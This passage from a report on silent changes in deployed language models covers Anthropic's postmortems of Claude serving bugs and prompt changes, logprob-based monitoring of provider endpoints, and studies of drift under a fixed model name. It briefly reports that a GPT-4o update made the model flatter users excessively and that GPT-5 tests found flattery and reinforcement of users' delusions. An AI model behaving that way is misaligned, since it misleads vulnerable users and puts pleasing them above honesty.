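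The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

Some evidence came from outside Anthropic. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the model had begun to reason less and do less research before editing code. This fits the lowered effort and the deleted reasoning, but session files alone can't distinguish those causes from a change in the model. InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. Other instructions about brevity may have remained, since Anthropic said the length limits had done harm in combination with other prompt changes.

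### Serving faults, a model update and altered system prompts

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes an earlier wave of complaints about Claude, in August and September 2025, to three infrastructure bugs, which had nothing to do with prompts.

Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and at its peak on 31 August it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

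The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third affected the fast, approximate method the software used to find the most probable next tokens, which sometimes left out the most probable one. Whether this happened depended partly on the batch size, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In the Feynman experiment described earlier, differences in batch size mostly led to equally good answers, but here they could cause clear mistakes.

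Benchmarks are poor at catching faults like the first one. At a rate of 0.8%, about four questions in a 500-question test on the live service would go to the wrong servers, which could lower the score by at most 0.8 points. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

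Comparing providers could have helped isolate the cause. The misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the output corruption did not affect either service. A user who sent the same prompt to the same model and got poor answers from Anthropic's own API but good ones from another provider would have had evidence of a serving fault.

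*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Many users had said that the flattery made the model unusable, which suggests that it appeared across many kinds of prompt.

The changes to Grok's system prompts on X that year are more like the length limits in Claude Code, because in both products the operator's hidden text changed while users could go on typing the same requests.

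These incidents can't show how often services get worse or how often the prompt is responsible. Companies are most likely to publish an account when complaints are loud and the company has found a cause. Such accounts leave out changes that nobody noticed and most complaints that came from chance or from a user's own rewording. Estimating a rate requires monitoring many services continuously, whether or not anyone has complained.

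### Monitoring with a single token

Chauvin and colleagues designed a cheap way to do this, called *logprob tracking*. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. The monitor sends a very short prompt, the letter "x", and asks for one token of output. It repeats this several times in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is the average distance between the two sets of averages:

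$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of distinct tokens returned, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. If a token is missing from one response, the monitor gives it the lowest log probability in that response. Suppose the API returns two tokens, whose averages move from −0.20 to −0.30 and from −2.10 to −1.80. The distances are 0.10 and 0.30, so $S$ is 0.20.

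Log probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, because of the batch effects described earlier. A *permutation test* checks whether $S$ is larger than this noise would produce. The tester pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates $S$, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the observed one. If 12 of 1,000 splits reach the observed value of 0.20, the p-value is 0.012, and a change is a better explanation than noise.

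In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. With ten responses from each model, an altered copy gave a higher $S$ than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The corresponding figure for a comparison based on 100 algebra questions was 88%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with logprob tracking and $332 with the algebra questions.

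The team then monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers for over four months. The table gives the results in endpoint-years, where one endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for a year.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
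| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Five others | 0.5 | 4 | 7.4 | 31 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years for OpenAI is reassuring but not conclusive. If changes occur independently, that result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

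For this monitoring, the researchers replaced the permutation test with a much stricter rule, counting a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means the typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The monitoring would therefore have missed many of the small changes the method detected in the laboratory, and the true rate of change may be higher than 0.86. The researchers also had no confirmed changes to check their alarms against. Two providers didn't reply to their questions, and two others declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

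An alarm shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. Adding a system prompt could trigger one as easily as changing the weights. In one case on Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer.

The method would also have missed most of the incidents above. Anthropic was not among the ten providers, and the April 2026 changes were in Claude Code, so they would not have affected a prompt sent straight to the API. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would appear in an average of only 0.2 of the 24 responses in each of the monitor's comparison windows. Only about 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return log probabilities.

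### Claims of change under a fixed model name

The 2023 study of GPT-4 by Chen and colleagues and the audit of AI peer reviews both compared model versions with different names. Several newer studies report that a model changed while its name stayed the same, though some ruled out more alternative explanations than others.

Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run through OpenAI's API in August and October 2025. In each of 14 conversations, one language model played a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories, and a fixed version of GPT-5 graded the replies. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as disagreeing with the user. In October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same period, which makes a fault in the simulated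 user or the grader unlikely.

However, according to OpenAI's documentation, the name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the service changed, but it doesn't show whether snapshots stay fixed.

API tests can be a poor guide to what users of a chat product see. In the same experiment, ChatGPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of harmful behaviour per turn through the API in October and 7.4 in the chat interface that month. Kirgis and colleagues list a different system prompt, safety filters and further training among the possible reasons for the difference.

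In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to judge a second model's answers to tasks. The second model used one of 11 strategies chosen at random, and a program gave more weight to the strategies that won. Liu measured how much practice on one type of task changed the weights for another type. The effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu confirmed that the procedure and the snapshot's name had not changed and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

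The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but a technical fault seems more likely than an update. Strategies were chosen at random, so even arbitrary verdicts would have shifted the weights differently in each run. Exact zeros in every run suggest that the program recorded no usable verdicts in June. The requests went through an intermediary company, and a problem at that company or in reading the replies could be the cause.

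On 27 June, Liu repeated the test with the same snapshot through a different service, and the strong effect returned. Liu takes this as proof that the intermediary did not cause the effect. The repeat test supports the May result, but it also makes a temporary fault in June more likely. It is still possible that OpenAI made an update and later reversed it.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about moral dilemmas in June and August 2026. Both rounds used the same command-line program and effort setting, which excluded differences in either as explanations for a change in the answers. Two of the measures recorded how much the form of a question affected the answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. With reasoning off, the effect of option order fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of replacing "approve" with "oppose" was −0.273 in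 both months.

Reasoning was turned off, so a change in how much the model reasoned can't explain the result. A general fault in the procedure is unlikely because the second measure stayed stable. The main comparison had only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%, so chance is a less likely explanation than the small sample suggests.

The prompts differed slightly because the program added the date and its own version number, which the model could see. According to Huang, Anthropic promises in its documentation to keep the weights and configuration fixed under this name, but says it may change the serving system, including its safety filters and the software that chooses tokens. Huang could not tell which part had changed.

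The difference was more obvious with reasoning on at low effort, when the model wrote 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. Not every model changes this much. When Huang sent identical prompts to Sonnet 4.5 two weeks apart, 98.8% of the answers matched.

A change can also last much longer than a few weeks while the model's name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Only one of the four models tested in September 2025 was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Because the pitch stayed the same, a difference in the question is an unlikely cause, but the decisions alone can't show whether the weights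 or the serving system changed.

Some changes last only a few days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Claude Sonnet 5 in its chat interface. The model usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days in September it gave the end of August. Its writing and its judgments on the test questions also changed on those days. To check whether this could be a coincidence, the researchers compared the result with all 475,020 ways of choosing six days from the 29 in the test.

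They suggest that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. It was apparently not the next release, Sonnet 5.5, which gave June 2026 as its cutoff. A temporary system prompt with a later date and other new instructions could also have produced the pattern.
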